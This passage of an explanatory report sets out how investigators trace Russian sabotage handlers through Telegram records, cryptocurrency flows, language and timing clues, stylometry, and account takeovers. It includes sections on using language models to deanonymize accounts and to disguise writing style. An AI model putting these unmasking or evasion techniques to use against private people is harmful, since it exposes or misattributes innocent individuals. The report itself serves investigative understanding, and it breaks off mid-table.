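Telegram's policy commits it to disclosing less than this law can require. According to Urbancik, Durov has said that the company "has never disclosed a single byte of private messages". Telegram has copies of cloud chats, so a judge's order for a handler's chats would test that position. RUSI says the company has a legal representative in Brussels for another EU law, the Digital Services Act, but criticises the EU's weak control over the company.

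The regulation does not apply in Britain, Norway or Denmark, where several of the cases described earlier took place. British agencies can send some requests directly to American companies under the US-UK Data Access Agreement. Snap, which runs Snapchat, delays publishing how many of these requests it receives, so outsiders can't tell how often police use this route.

### How investigators trace a cryptocurrency payment

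Bitcoin transactions go into a public ledger that can't be altered unnoticed. The ledger shows the amount, the time and the addresses, which are strings of characters that work like account numbers, but no names. Once police have an address from a recruit's phone, they can see which addresses sent it money and trace the payments further back.

Most bitcoin users have many addresses, so analysts try to group those that belong to one owner. A single payment can draw on several addresses, and the sender needs a secret key for each. Analysts therefore assume that one person or company holds all the keys. This assumption fails when strangers combine their payments in one transaction. Even when it is correct, the holder may be a company that keeps the keys for thousands of customers.

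The method does not work the same way for USDT, a dollar-tied token that some handlers use, because a USDT transfer normally comes from a single address. Analysts must rely on other patterns, such as several payments from the same source.

To link a cryptocurrency payment to a name, investigators usually need records from an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. A regulated exchange has to identify its customers, and police can ask it who owns an account. Investigators can't trace a payment through an exchange using the ledger alone, because the exchange pools its customers' money. Only the exchange's own records show which customer ordered a given withdrawal.

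Cash is even harder to trace. RUSI describes informal cash desks that swap large sums with little or no identification and can change their addresses in a few clicks. To map these desks, investigators have to visit each one and record its addresses. Some exchanges are also out of investigators' reach. The United States, Germany and Finland took down the infrastructure of Garantex, a sanctioned Russian exchange, in March 2025, but according to Transparency International Russia's *Crypto Laundromat*, it re-emerged under new names.

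Police may have no payment to trace if they arrest a recruit before the attack. The recruiter in OCCRP's undercover test, for example, promised cryptocurrency only "after a mission is done".

### An invented example

Suppose police arrest a recruit whose phone shows a bitcoin payment arriving two minutes after the handler wrote that it was on its way. The payment drew on two addresses, A and B. An exchange had earlier sent bitcoin to B for a customer registered as Marek N.

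| Step | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A and B paid the recruit's address | The public ledger | Certain |
| The handler arranged the payment | The time and amount match the chat | Probable |
| A and B have the same owner | One transaction spent from both | Probable |
| B received bitcoin from the exchange | A tracing company's label, which the exchange then confirms | Probable at first, then certain |
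| The withdrawal came from Marek N.'s account | The exchange's records | Certain |
| Marek N. controlled B himself | He told the exchange that B was his | Probable |
| Marek N. is the handler | No evidence yet | A guess |

Once the exchange has confirmed the withdrawal, three probable steps remain. If each is 90 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that Marek N. controlled the money that paid the recruit on the handler's orders is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If the chance that he is then the handler, rather than, say, a broker who sold bitcoin for cash, is one in three, the chance that all four are true is only about 24 percent. Questioning him would still be worthwhile, since even a broker may remember the buyer.

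EU rules on cryptocurrency transfers help with some of these steps. Since 30 December 2024, Regulation 2023/1113 has required exchanges to collect the sender's and recipient's names and pass them to the recipient's exchange, whatever the amount. When a customer sends more than €1,000 to a private wallet, meaning one that no company manages, the exchange must also assess whether the customer controls it. Smaller transfers, like many of the payments to recruits, don't require this check. The regulation doesn't cover transfers directly between two private wallets.

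### Payments that linked recruits or led to a paymaster

At RUSI's Warsaw workshop, a participant from the tracing industry described three saboteurs in Europe who had each received about $1,000 in USDT. Analysts traced all three payments to the same wallet, which probably belonged to a broker in Ukraine who exchanged cash for cryptocurrency. The participant said the case was attributed to the GRU.

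The shared wallet linked recruits who might not have known of each other, and could have done so even if their handlers had used different handles. But a broker serves many customers, so two people paid from one wallet may have nothing else in common. RUSI does not name the case or say that police identified whoever paid the broker. Tracing companies also have an interest in showing that their methods work.

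RUSI suggests that a reused wallet could help police spot other recruits while they are still active. Police would need to know about the wallet in time, but they usually identify handlers' wallets only after making arrests.

In November 2025, Britain's National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence had used a laundering network called Smart to help fund a spy ring of six Bulgarians run by Jan Marsalek, a former executive of the payments company Wirecard. Bloomberg's *Cash-for-Crypto Laundromat Used to Fund Marsalek’s UK Spy Ring* (2025) identifies Smart's operator as Ekaterina Zhdanova, a Russian businesswoman. The ring spied on journalists and plotted assassinations. Its members received prison sentences totalling 50 years in May 2025, according to The Record's *UK drug funds flowed into bank tied to Russian spy services, military*.

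According to the National Crime Agency, such a network takes in money in one country and pays out the same value in another, often by swapping cryptocurrency for cash. The payer's money does not have to reach the recruit, so no single ledger shows the whole payment. The agency was investigating Smart as a laundering business with many kinds of customers, and had announced the network's disruption nearly a year before it disclosed the link to the spies. It may therefore have started with the paymaster and found the recruits from there, rather than starting with the recruits' phones.

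An ordinary bank can be easier to work with. In the Lielvārde case, for example, payments led Latvian investigators to Martins Griķis. A Polish security chief quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Using Cryptocurrency to Fund Sabotage Operations Across EU* said that cryptocurrency had largely financed a GRU network uncovered in Poland in 2023. This was presumably the ring run by "Andrii", who is still unidentified.

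### Laken Pavan and the $600 million wallet

In May 2024, Laken Pavan, a 17-year-old Canadian, asked a hotel receptionist in Warsaw to call the police, then confessed to working for the FSB. He pleaded guilty and received 20 months in prison. *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy* (Saito, Koper and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case from more than 1,400 pages of court documents, including all his messages with his handler, "Slon" ("Elephant").

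Slon had sent him two bitcoin payments totaling just over $500. At the reporters' request, two tracing companies followed the money back through two wallets that Pavan said were Slon's, then through two intermediary wallets, to a large wallet that had handled $600 million since June 2022. Nobody could establish who owned it.

One of the companies noticed that the related wallets sent money during Moscow business hours. That fits the FSB, but it also fits any ordinary business in Moscow or in Istanbul, which is in the same time zone. The large wallet had also sent money to Garantex, which had many other customers. Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's Cybercrime Bureau, told the reporters that transaction patterns alone were not enough to show that Russian services were behind the wallets.

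The other company, Global Ledger, calls the wallets "FSB-linked" in *Crypto Clues in the Teen Spy Case* and sees signs of laundering in how the money was split up and combined with larger sums. RUSI, by contrast, stresses that nobody in this case used a mixer or any other time-consuming means of concealment. A large payment business could also produce the pattern Global Ledger describes, since it would pay out small sums from a big pool.

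An innocent transfer can look suspicious in payment records. A third payment to Pavan was labelled as coming from his mother but had passed through more than 15 wallets, so Global Ledger suggested that the sender might be someone else hiding the money's origin. However, Pavan had asked his mother for money when he ran short, and Global Ledger accepts that an ordinary payment service could have produced the same trail.

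Pavan's testimony revealed more about Slon than the payments did. FSB officers had introduced the two in person in Russian-occupied Donetsk, and Slon had driven Pavan to the bus station there. Pavan never learned Slon's real name, but he could describe him as a man who looked to be in his thirties.

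## Identifying the person behind a handle

Laken Pavan could describe his handler because the two had met. Most recruits have only the handler's messages, which investigators can search for clues in the language, the timing, and security mistakes, such as a photo or phone number the handler has also used under a real name. Language and timing usually narrow the search to a group of people, but a security mistake can lead to one person.

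### Language

Mistakes often reveal a writer's first language. Russian has no equivalents of "a" and "the", so Russian speakers tend to leave them out in English. Many also type a smile as a closing bracket with no colon, and may keep doing so when they switch languages. Dialect can point to a region. A Spanish speaker who calls a bus a *guagua* probably comes from the Caribbean or the Canary Islands.

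Signs of translation are harder to interpret. An idiom that makes sense only in Russian suggests that the writer was thinking in Russian or used software to translate a Russian text. But the person who posted the text may not have written it. LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026) reports that tens of millions of nearly identical posts offering high pay have appeared on Telegram since the start of 2026. An analyst studying the wording of one such post would learn about the author of the template, who may never have dealt with a recruit. Answers to a recruit's own questions are better evidence, because the handler probably had to write them on the spot.

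### Timing

Every message on a recruit's phone is timestamped. A handler who writes only between nine and six Moscow time, Monday to Friday, may have an office job there, but could also be in Istanbul or, in summer, in Riga, where the time is the same. The change to winter time can help distinguish Moscow from Riga, because Russia doesn't change its clocks. If a handler in Moscow keeps the same hours, a recruit in Warsaw will receive the first message of the day an hour earlier from late October. Messages from a handler in Riga would keep arriving at the same local time.

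Holidays can also suggest which country's calendar a handler follows. In Russia, 25 December is an ordinary working day and the New Year break lasts until 8 January. A handler who is busy on 25 December and silent in the first week of January is probably following the Russian calendar.

Reply times are better evidence of how an account is run than of where. RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* describes a test in which a reporter posing as a Riga resident filled in the questionnaire of a Telegram recruitment bot called "GRU" on a weekday evening. Within three minutes, someone who was apparently a real person replied, and later asked for photographs of Ukrainian fuel trucks at the port. Somebody was therefore on duty, or at least watching a phone, after office hours. If an account replies that fast at all hours, several people may be sharing it, in which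 case its active hours reflect their shifts.

Timing can also connect accounts. RFE/RL found that a Czech and a Polish Telegram channel had posted a link to an earlier recruitment bot within minutes of each other, at about 2.10 pm Moscow time on 25 April 2025. The channels also dated from the same day in 2022 and had nearly identical profile pictures. They probably have the same operator, or operators who take instructions from the same source, but none of this identifies the operator or source.

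### Security slips: the case of Kiberphant0m

People are often less careful on their older accounts, which they opened before they had much to hide. The best-documented example is the hacker Kiberphant0m, who sold phone records stolen from the American companies AT&T and Verizon. He did not direct saboteurs, but investigators faced the same problem of finding the person behind a handle, and the case ended in an arrest.

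Krebs (2024), in *Hacker in Snowflake Extortions May Be a U.S. Soldier*, traced Kiberphant0m from one account to the next. In June 2024, after another Telegram user mocked him as a nobody, a user called Buttholio boasted of being Kiberphant0m. An impostor could have written that, but five months earlier somebody had greeted Kiberphant0m as "buttholio" in another channel and got a friendly answer, which is harder to fake. In 2023, a user called Buttholio in a video game chat room had recommended the servers in Korea and explained, "I am a u.s. soldier".

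Kiberphant0m had also twice told other users that his second Telegram username was "reverseshell". In 2022 the owner of that account had claimed to be a US Army soldier and posted a picture of someone in military fatigues from the waist down. When an opponent attacked his internet connection, he replied that they had hit "military base contracted wifi".

Krebs concluded in November 2024 that the person using the handle Kiberphant0m was probably an American soldier who was or had recently been stationed in South Korea. Kiberphant0m told him that the soldier was an invented character. *U.S. Army Soldier Arrested in AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (Krebs, 2024) reports that on 20 December federal authorities arrested Cameron Wagenius, a 20-year-old army communications specialist who had spent two years at a base in South Korea. Wagenius pleaded guilty in 2025.

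The published clues fit thousands of people, since the United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea. Something else must have led to Wagenius. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B, who helped identify him, says she and her colleagues found his mistake on 10 November, but she does not say what it was.

Other people's phone contacts can reveal the name behind a number. According to the Kosovan newspaper Koha, investigators linked phone numbers belonging to Kolosovsky, a former taxi driver, to Telegram channels involved in smuggling, fake documents and equipment for stealing cars. People who had his number often saved it under "Aleksei" and a make of car, such as Lexus or Toyota. A username can also contain part of a person's name. Yaroslav Mikhailov, the alleged coordinator of the 2024 parcel plot, used a short form of his first name in his.

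### "Dios" and what Murillo could say about him

In July 2024, Romanian police stopped Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa, a 34-year-old Colombian, near a recycling plant in Bucharest. According to Corriere del Ticino's *L'ex ballerino diventato spia di Mosca* (2026), he said he was supposed to start a fire there for a man he had met online who called himself Adrian or Dios ("God" in Spanish).

Murillo had served six years in the Colombian army and wanted to fight for Ukraine, where foreign soldiers can earn a few thousand euros a month. Dios contacted him in a Facebook group for Latin Americans with the same plan. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes what followed, based on confidential court documents that journalists had read. Dios said he belonged to a special group and offered Murillo "special tasks" in Europe. Dios arranged the flights, accommodation and ground transport,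 and sent a satellite image on which he had marked the plant and an oil well. Murillo was to photograph and film both before burning them.

Murillo had never met Dios and said he did not know who he was working for. He could give investigators two aliases, the Facebook group, the messages and the image. The travel bookings may have been more useful, because somebody had to pay for them. Murillo said he had never intended to start the fire and only wanted to get to Europe on his way to Ukraine. In 2025, a Romanian court sentenced him to six years for attempted sabotage.

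On 14 September 2026, the broadcasters Deutsche Welle (DW) of Germany, LRT of Lithuania, RTVE of Spain and Czech Television identified Dios as Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a Cuban who teaches salsa and bachata in Petrozavodsk, in northern Russia. They found that he had recruited at least a dozen people, of whom police have caught at least nine. *Cuban Dance Instructor Orchestrated Sabotage Attacks Across Europe from Russia* (Fernandez, 2026) lists the targets as two building-materials businesses in Poland, a bus garage in the Czech Republic, the plant in Bucharest and equipment at a Lithuanian company. 14ymedio's *Dos cubanos al servicio de Rusia reclutan agentes para cometer actos terroristas* (2026) adds the IKEA fire in Vilnius and the incendiary parcels. The other accounts do not connect him with either, so the broadcasters may have mentioned the fire and the parcels only as background.

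### Which clues identified Dios

According to DW's *Cuban dance teacher ordered EU sabotage attacks from Russia* (2026), accounts linked to Dios had posted job adverts in a group for Cubans living in Russia, in Russian in a chat about work in Poland, and in Spanish in a group for Latin Americans. Someone who writes in both languages and recruits among Cubans in Russia may well be a Cuban in Russia. The times of the posts would have done little to narrow down the location, since Petrozavodsk is in the same time zone as Moscow.

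Records and witnesses probably helped more than analysis of how Dios wrote. DW and its partners say they used classified court documents, official statements, social media posts, leaked data and dozens of interviews, but they do not list any analysis of his writing. The leaked data suggest that Romagoza sought loans from several lenders in 2023, and people who apply for a loan normally give their real name and phone number. If one of the Dios recruiting accounts used the same number, that would have been enough to connect it to Romagoza, but this is a guess about how the journalists identified him.

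The journalists may also have started with Romagoza's name. Lithuanian prosecutors had put him on an international wanted list, and Alvarez (2026), in *Cuban Dance Instructor Sought for Ties to Russian Sabotage Network in Europe*, writes that he was already wanted in April 2026. If so, the journalists traced a known suspect to his dance studio, and their identification is not independent of the prosecutors'.

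The two failed arson attempts in Šiauliai, Lithuania, in September 2024 offered better leads than Murillo's arrest. According to Lrytas' *Žiniasklaida* (2026), which draws on the indictment, police caught the first pair of men in Riga the same day and detained a Cuban woman, accused of inspecting the damage, before she could leave. Spain later handed over the Colombian intermediary. Because the woman is Cuban and was sent from Russia, she is more likely than Murillo to have known Romagoza personally, though there is no public account of her naming him.

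Romagoza's life has not visibly changed since he was identified. He is believed to be in Russia, whose citizenship he obtained in 2022. In April 2026 his studio published a video of him teaching, and at about the same time he joined at least two more Facebook groups for Latin Americans seeking work in Poland. Keir Giles, a specialist on Russia, told DW that Moscow does not need to take much care to hide its involvement because it faces "no real consequences" for being caught.

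### Measuring a writer's style

Authorship analysis uses counts instead of an expert's impression of a text. A program counts features that writers rarely think about, such as punctuation, word length and common letter sequences, in the handler's messages and in texts by a known person. It then estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the similarity between them would be if one person had written both than if two people had. A ratio of 10 means that the similarity is ten times as likely with one author as with two. It does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance of a single author, because that chance also depends on how many other people could have written the messages.

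Identifying an author by writing style produces many errors when the texts are short. Ishihara (2017), in *Strength of Forensic Text Comparison Evidence from Stylometric Features*, tested a stylometric method on chat logs by 115 people. It correctly judged whether two samples had the same author about 76 percent of the time with 500-word samples and about 94 percent of the time with 2,500-word samples. If false matches and missed matches are equally common, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.24, or about 3, with the shorter samples and 0.94/0.06, or about 16, with the longer ones.

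A handler who sends only an address and a price will not write 2,500 words, though one who coaches a recruit for months easily could. Real cases are also harder than this test, which compared chats with other chats. Investigators may have to compare a handler's Telegram messages with a suspect's Facebook posts, possibly in another language. They also need a suspect first, because a program can't compare the messages with the writing of an officer they don't know about.

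### A worked example

Suppose police have a list of 5,000 people, such as the members of several job-seekers' groups, and are sure the handler is one of them. All the figures in this example are invented except the accuracy of the style test, which is that of Ishihara's test with 2,500 words. The test matches the handler 94 percent of the time and each innocent person 6 percent of the time. The handler has a 90 percent chance of keeping Moscow hours, and an innocent person has a 20 percent chance, so a time-zone match has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

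Before looking at any evidence, the odds that a particular person is the handler are 1 to 4,999. Police multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of each clue that fits:

1/4,999 × 15.7 × 4.5 = 0.014

The probability is about 1.4 percent. It is this low because the style test rules out 94 percent of the innocent people but still matches about 300 of them, and about 60 of those also keep Moscow hours.

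Suppose the handler's profile picture also appears on one candidate's personal account. If the real handler's account would have a matching picture half the time and an innocent person's would have one once in 10,000 times, the likelihood ratio is 5,000.

| Evidence that fits a candidate | Innocent people it would also fit | Chance that the candidate is the handler |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4,999 | 0.02% |
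| Style | About 300 | 0.3% |
| Style and time zone | About 60 | 1.4% |
| Style, time zone and picture | 0.006 on average | 98.6% |

The picture alone would raise the chance to about 50 percent, and the two weaker clues raise it from there to nearly 99 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent among innocent people, and style and time zone often are not. Someone who grew up in Moscow is more likely both to write like a handler from Moscow and to live there. If 60 percent of the 300 innocent people with a matching style keep Moscow hours, rather than 20 percent, 180 of them remain and the chance falls from 1.4 to about 0.5 percent. The time zone then adds very little, because the style match has already selected people from that region.

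The handler may also be missing from the list. An officer in Moscow who never joined the job-seekers' groups would not be on it, and the best match would then be an innocent person. If the list has only a 50 percent chance of including the handler, the 1.4 percent falls to 0.7 percent.

### Unmasking accounts with language models

Krebs had to connect remarks scattered over several years and several accounts, one of which had posted more than 4,200 messages since January 2024. Language models can now do much of that reading. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step system. A model extracts personal details, such as the writer's job, city and interests, from an anonymous account's posts. A search then finds other accounts, named or not, with similar details, and a model compares the best candidates and decides whether any is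 a match.

In the most successful test, the system found the right match for 68 percent of users, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. Tianshi Li (2026) used ordinary models with web search on interviews with 24 scientists that Anthropic had published without names, and linked six of the interviews to particular scientific papers and so to their authors.

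These methods rely more on what people write about themselves than on style, so they should work best on somebody like Kiberphant0m, who chatted about games and army life. They have little to work with if a handler writes only about targets and fees. They also need other writing by the same person to match against, such as posts from a personal account or an older handle. One wrong match in ten may be acceptable if police check each match as a lead, but it is far too many to justify an arrest on the match alone.

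### Disguised style and planted clues

Handlers can imitate someone else's style or hide their own. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, asked volunteers with no training to do both. When the volunteers hid their style, programs that identify authors by style did no better than guessing. When they imitated a particular author, they fooled the programs up to 67 percent of the time. Running a text through translation software did not hide its author well, but current language models can rewrite a message completely, and the style that remains may be mostly the model's. Determining whether a model wrote the message in the first place is a separate problem, which arises again with AI handlers.

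This is a good reason to give style little weight when a handler may be using such tools. A mismatch should also count for little, because it may only mean that the disguise worked. Imitation is more dangerous than disguise because it can direct suspicion at an innocent person. However, rewriting a message does not change when the handler sent it, or hide a phone number or an old account.

People can also plant slips, as Kiberphant0m claimed to have done. One way to test such a claim is to ask how much work the deception would have taken. He would have had to start posing as a soldier on a different account in 2022, two years before anyone was looking for him, and then let other people make the connection. A single convenient clue that appears after an arrest deserves much more suspicion.

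### Who employs the recruiter

Identifying Romagoza does not establish who he worked for. His debts could have made him useful to an intelligence service, but they could also have led him to work for a criminal. Corriere del Ticino says only that the secret services may have recruited him. Fernandez writes that only Lithuanian prosecutors have publicly blamed the GRU, whereas Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026) says that the Lithuanian, Polish and Romanian authorities all link part of the network to the GRU. Both may be right if the Polish and Romanian authorities told only the journalists.

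The attribution to the GRU does not depend on identifying Dios. ICCT attributed the Šiauliai attempts to the GRU in February 2026, seven months before the broadcasters published his name. As at Leyton, the target supports the attribution. It was a set of mobile stations for analysing radio signals, worth up to €1.5 million and meant for Ukraine's armed forces.

The recruitment bot that RFE/RL's reporter tested raises the same problem, because its advertising video ends with the signature of Russian military intelligence, which anybody could have added. Systema, RFE/RL's Russian investigative unit, identified the man behind the video and the bots as Yevgeny Rasskazov, a neo-Nazi blogger who has fought in Ukraine. He is deputy head of the Melodiya Intelligence Center, which officials of a volunteer brigade called Española set up in early 2024.

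RFE/RL describes Melodiya as affiliated with the GRU. Española is nominally independent, but it belongs to a web of militias with ties to the GRU, and in 2023 the agency's second-in-command gave a medal to one of its veterans. These are good reasons to think the organisations work together, but they don't show who pays Rasskazov or gives him orders, and the article doesn't give the evidence connecting him to the bots. RFE/RL also says it is unclear whether he made the videos himself, and he may not have been the person who answered its reporter.

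## Continuing the conversation from an arrested recruit's account

If police keep an arrest quiet, they can continue the conversation from the recruit's account, a tactic called account takeover. The handler may then write more than what is already on the recruit's phone. Sometimes the recruit agrees to cooperate and types the messages while officers watch.

### What more messages could reveal

The next target is the most urgent thing to learn. On the day police arrested Dylan Earl, his handler suggested a new kidnapping, so an officer replying from Earl's phone that evening might have learned more about it. A handler may also reveal other recruits by telling the supposed recruit to work with a partner or collect a bag from someone.

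A new payment is easier to follow than an old one, because exchanges and internet providers are more likely to still have the records. New logins help for the same reason, since the last IP address Telegram has for an abandoned account may be months old. Longer conversations also give analysts more text to compare and more chances to catch a security mistake.

Police would learn more from a meeting with the handler than from any of this, but a handler in Russia won't come to one. Someone in Europe may still have to deliver a weapon or cash, and police could watch the delivery site and follow that person.

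### Cases in which police wrote as someone else

The best-known takeover was on Silk Road, an online drug market whose owner used the handle Dread Pirate Roberts. In the summer of 2013 Jared Der-Yeghiayan, an American federal agent, took over the account of a staff member called "cirrus" and kept doing her job, as he testified at the owner's trial in 2015. Meanwhile, other investigators had come to suspect Ross Ulbricht, partly because of an old forum post that gave his email address. On 1 October 2013 Der-Yeghiayan, writing as cirrus, got Dread Pirate Roberts to log in while officers were watching Ulbricht in a San Francisco library. They arrested him with his laptop open and the owner's account on the screen, which tied him to the handle.

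Police in Guelph, Ontario, did something similar on a smaller scale in June 2017. According to *Split SCC Decision Upholds Police Impersonation Technique Due to Exigent Circumstances*, a case summary by the law firm AHBL, they had just arrested a known drug dealer when messages from "Dew", who seemed to be offering drugs, appeared on one of his phones. Officers replied as the dealer and asked for a delivery. After two hours and 35 texts, Dwayne Campbell arrived with 14.33 grams of heroin mixed with fentanyl.

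In *R. v. Campbell* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2024), Campbell admitted writing the later texts but said that someone else had sent the first four and then given him the phone. If a handler ever agreed to a meeting, police would face the same difficulty, because the person who came might not be the person who had been writing.

After the FBI caught Hector Monsegur, a member of the hacking group LulzSec, in June 2011, he continued to chat as "Sabu" for about nine months, writing the messages himself under the FBI's supervision. Prosecutors later credited him with helping to identify and convict eight accomplices. Contact ended when prosecutors announced charges against several of his accomplices.

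Ukraine's security service, the SSU, has described related methods. In *SSU conducts unprecedented special operation exposing FSB top mole in its ranks*, it says it watched a senior officer who was spying for the FSB, used him to mislead the Russians while he was still free, and then detained him. In May 2018 the SSU faked the murder of Arkady Babchenko, a Russian journalist living in Kyiv, after the man hired to kill him had gone to the authorities. The service said that convincing the organiser that Babchenko was dead helped it learn the names of dozens of other possible victims.

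No known public report describes police writing to a Russian sabotage handler from an arrested recruit's account. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The American and Canadian cases are public because the person at the other end was within reach and went on trial. A conversation that leads only to an office in Moscow produces no trial, and the service involved has reason to keep the method quiet so it can use it again. Arrest announcements can also be too vague to settle the question. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains FSB agent group spying on Defence Forces* credits a "multi-stage special operation" with catching three men who worked separately for one Russian handler, which could equally mean an account takeover, surveillance or a comparison of their phones.

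### What Privet Bot told "Ivanov"

The closest public experiment is the undercover chat that Delfi, OCCRP and their partners had with Privet Bot on 10 July 2024. The reporters posed as Valeri Ivanov, an invented Estonian with a family, a job, hobbies and a profile on the Russian social network VKontakte. OCCRP describes the recruiter as brisk and sometimes rude, though some messages included smiley faces.

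The recruiter asked which grenade launchers Ivanov had used in the army and whether he had ever killed anyone. He then offered Ivanov a choice of burning a Ukrainian military vehicle, burning a truck carrying military equipment, or killing "a fascist on Baltic territory". The pay was $10,000 for a tank, an armoured vehicle, a modern gun or a murder. A civilian car, the recruiter said, was "not even a mission". He also suggested radar stations and fuel depots, but did not answer when Ivanov asked for an address. In the last message, the recruiter told him to "make a suggestion", and the journalists ended the conversation there.

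None of this gave the journalists a name, a location, a colleague or a specific target. They also had no payment to trace, and police posing as a new recruit wouldn't be paid unless they could fake an attack.

A recruit the handler trusted could expect more detail. Earl's handler told him which warehouse to burn and gave him the names of people to kidnap. Earning that trust from scratch can take months. According to EBU, a Belgian reporter who joined a pro-Russian hacking group on Telegram got a first task only after several months and several interviews. Police who take over a recruit's account start with whatever trust the recruit has already earned. But even Earl apparently never learned who his handler was in nearly ten months, so a takeover seems more likely to reveal the handler's plans than the handler's identity.

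In another undercover test, the journalists learned more from someone outside the chat. A reporter from Novaya Gazeta Europe wrote to a different Telegram bot, which was looking for people to spy on NATO sites. Its operator replied within half an hour, saying that the people answering messages served in Russia's Airborne Forces. To check this, the reporter contacted Ksenia Temnik, a lawyer at Crimea's military enlistment office, whom the reporter had found through the bot's advertisements, which she had been sharing. Meduza quotes her reply: "Yes, they're definitely our guys." She might have been wrong or boasting, but she was a named official.

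### Who runs Privet Bot, and what became of it

Nobody has found a comparable witness for Privet Bot. The advertisements in Grey Zone and the British court's finding connect the account to Wagner, but not to any individual. European officials called the former Wagner recruiters now working for the GRU an "effective — if crude" tool, according to The Moscow Times (2026). That description would fit the person who wrote to Ivanov, but also many other people. Yevgeny Rasskazov, the man RFE/RL identified, is linked to a different bot.

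The journalists asked the account for comment and got no reply. They contacted Telegram on 23 September 2024, after which Grey Zone and several smaller channels that had advertised Privet Bot became unavailable in the app to users with phone numbers from several EU countries. Telegram said that no EU authority had ever reported the channels through the official route. Meduza writes that Telegram also confirmed blocking the bot, but the statement OCCRP quotes covers only the channels. The account has since been closed, and it isn't clear whether Telegram or the handler closed it.

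Closing a recruiting account protects people who might have answered its advertisements, but it also cuts off any officer writing to it. A security service may therefore prefer to leave a recruiting channel open and watch it. Estonia's service told OCCRP that it monitors Telegram and pays special attention to "the active people", though it would not discuss Privet Bot.

### How a handler finds out

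A takeover works only while the handler believes the recruit is free. Relatives and accomplices soon notice an arrest, and court hearings are often public. Ashton Evans read about Earl's arrest online. In November 2026 the press took about three days to report that the SSU had detained a 21-year-old woman over the poisoning of a former border guard, and her handler could have read about the arrest then. Stanovych (2026) writes in *Ukrainian woman seeks love on Telegram and finds a handler instead* that investigators had not said who the handler worked for.

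The conversation itself may also make the handler suspicious. A recruit who normally answers within minutes goes silent while officers unlock the phone and get legal approval. An officer who then takes over may miss a private joke or write more correctly than the recruit does. A cooperating recruit can help, but could also slip in a warning that the officers don't recognise.

A handler who has guessed that police are using the recruit's account can keep writing, name a false target and watch where police turn up. Privet Bot's advertisement of 7 July 2024 had passed off old industrial accidents as sabotage in Romania, so the people behind it were willing to lie to recruits. Police would need to check anything the handler told them against other evidence.

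### The duty to prevent harm, and the risk to the recruit

Keeping a handler talking may endanger other people. If the supposed recruit keeps making excuses, the handler can give the job to somebody else. Police who learn of a target have to protect it, but a handler who learns of guards outside a warehouse may conclude that someone has talked.

Keeping a handler talking can also protect people. If an officer had posed as Johannes Natland and replied to Agent 47 after the arrest in Huddersfield, police might have learned whom Natland was supposed to kill. No known public account says whether anyone tried.

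A handler will eventually want proof that the job is done. Police can't commit the crime to provide it, so they have to stall or fake it. The SSU's staged murder fooled the organiser, but it also fooled Babchenko's friends and the world's press for a day. Press freedom groups condemned it because it gave people a reason to doubt reports of real attacks on journalists.

The recruit also takes a risk by cooperating. Handlers often have a copy of the recruit's identity papers and know where the recruit lives, and they will eventually realize who helped the police. American officials moved Monsegur and some of his relatives after people threatened him. A disposable agent who can expect a fairly short sentence may decide that the credit for cooperating isn't worth the risk.

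### Searches and entrapment

The Canadian Supreme Court had to decide whether police could answer the dealer's texts without a warrant. Six of the nine judges upheld Campbell's conviction. Five of the six agreed that he could expect privacy in the conversation even though the phone belonged to someone else, which made the officers' replies a search. They excused the missing warrant only because a deadly drug was about to reach users. The court rejected the prosecution's argument that the dealer's arrest justified the search and the defence's argument that the officers had carried out a wiretap. The three dissenting judges did not find a sufficient emergency and called the "technique of hijacking an existing identity" a "particularly insidious invasion by police".

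On that reasoning, Canadian police would need a warrant to write to a handler for weeks, since they would have time to get one. A recruit's consent might not be enough either, because the judges protected the privacy of the other person in the conversation. A handler in Moscow is unlikely to complain, but a co-recruit whom police found through the messages could.

Australia has a specific warrant for this, which lets two federal agencies secretly take control of someone's online account to gather evidence of a serious crime. *Account Takeover Warrants* (Anderson, 2025) reports that the federal police obtained four in the year to June 2025 and the other agency none. The first two, in an earlier year, were for investigations into child abuse material, according to InnovationAus. AIIA (2024), a technology industry group, counted 21 warrants but only one arrest in three years under the law that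 introduced this and two other powers. Some of those warrants were for disrupting crime or collecting intelligence, so arrests are an incomplete measure of their value. InnovationAus' *Hacking powers handed out without safeguard, review finds* reports that an official review in 2025 called the powers "extraordinary and invasive" but effective.

Entrapment rules limit what officers may write. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because undercover officers had incited a man to supply heroin, without evidence that he would otherwise have done so. The fairness of a trial can therefore depend on whether police joined a crime already under way or caused one. The Swedish Supreme Court's *The significance of the police taking provocative measures* concerns an officer who posed as a buyer to answer a drug advertisement. The court took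 into account that the seller had already been using the same phone number to sell drugs.

A handler who has been ordering arson for months would struggle to argue that police gave them the idea. The greater danger is that an officer posing as a recruit will draw in someone who had no plans to commit a crime, either by offering to find helpers or by asking the handler to send some.

### Keep talking, or announce the arrest?

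Announcing an arrest early can bring in witnesses, warn likely targets and show people tempted by the money that recruits get caught. It does less to stop the handler. Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, told Edwards that when police catch one recruit, Russia "easily replaces them with several others hired through Telegram".

The value of delaying the announcement of an arrest depends on how quickly the arrest becomes known. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day of conversation gives police a 10 percent chance of a useful lead. If they don't get one that day, there is a 20 percent chance that the handler learns of the arrest or loses interest before the next. The chance of ever getting a lead is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 36 percent, compared with 10 percent if police announce the arrest after one day. The first three days account for nearly two-thirds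 of that 36 percent, so even a short delay helps considerably.

These figures leave out what the handler might do in the meantime, which can matter more than the odds of a lead.

| Situation | Better choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
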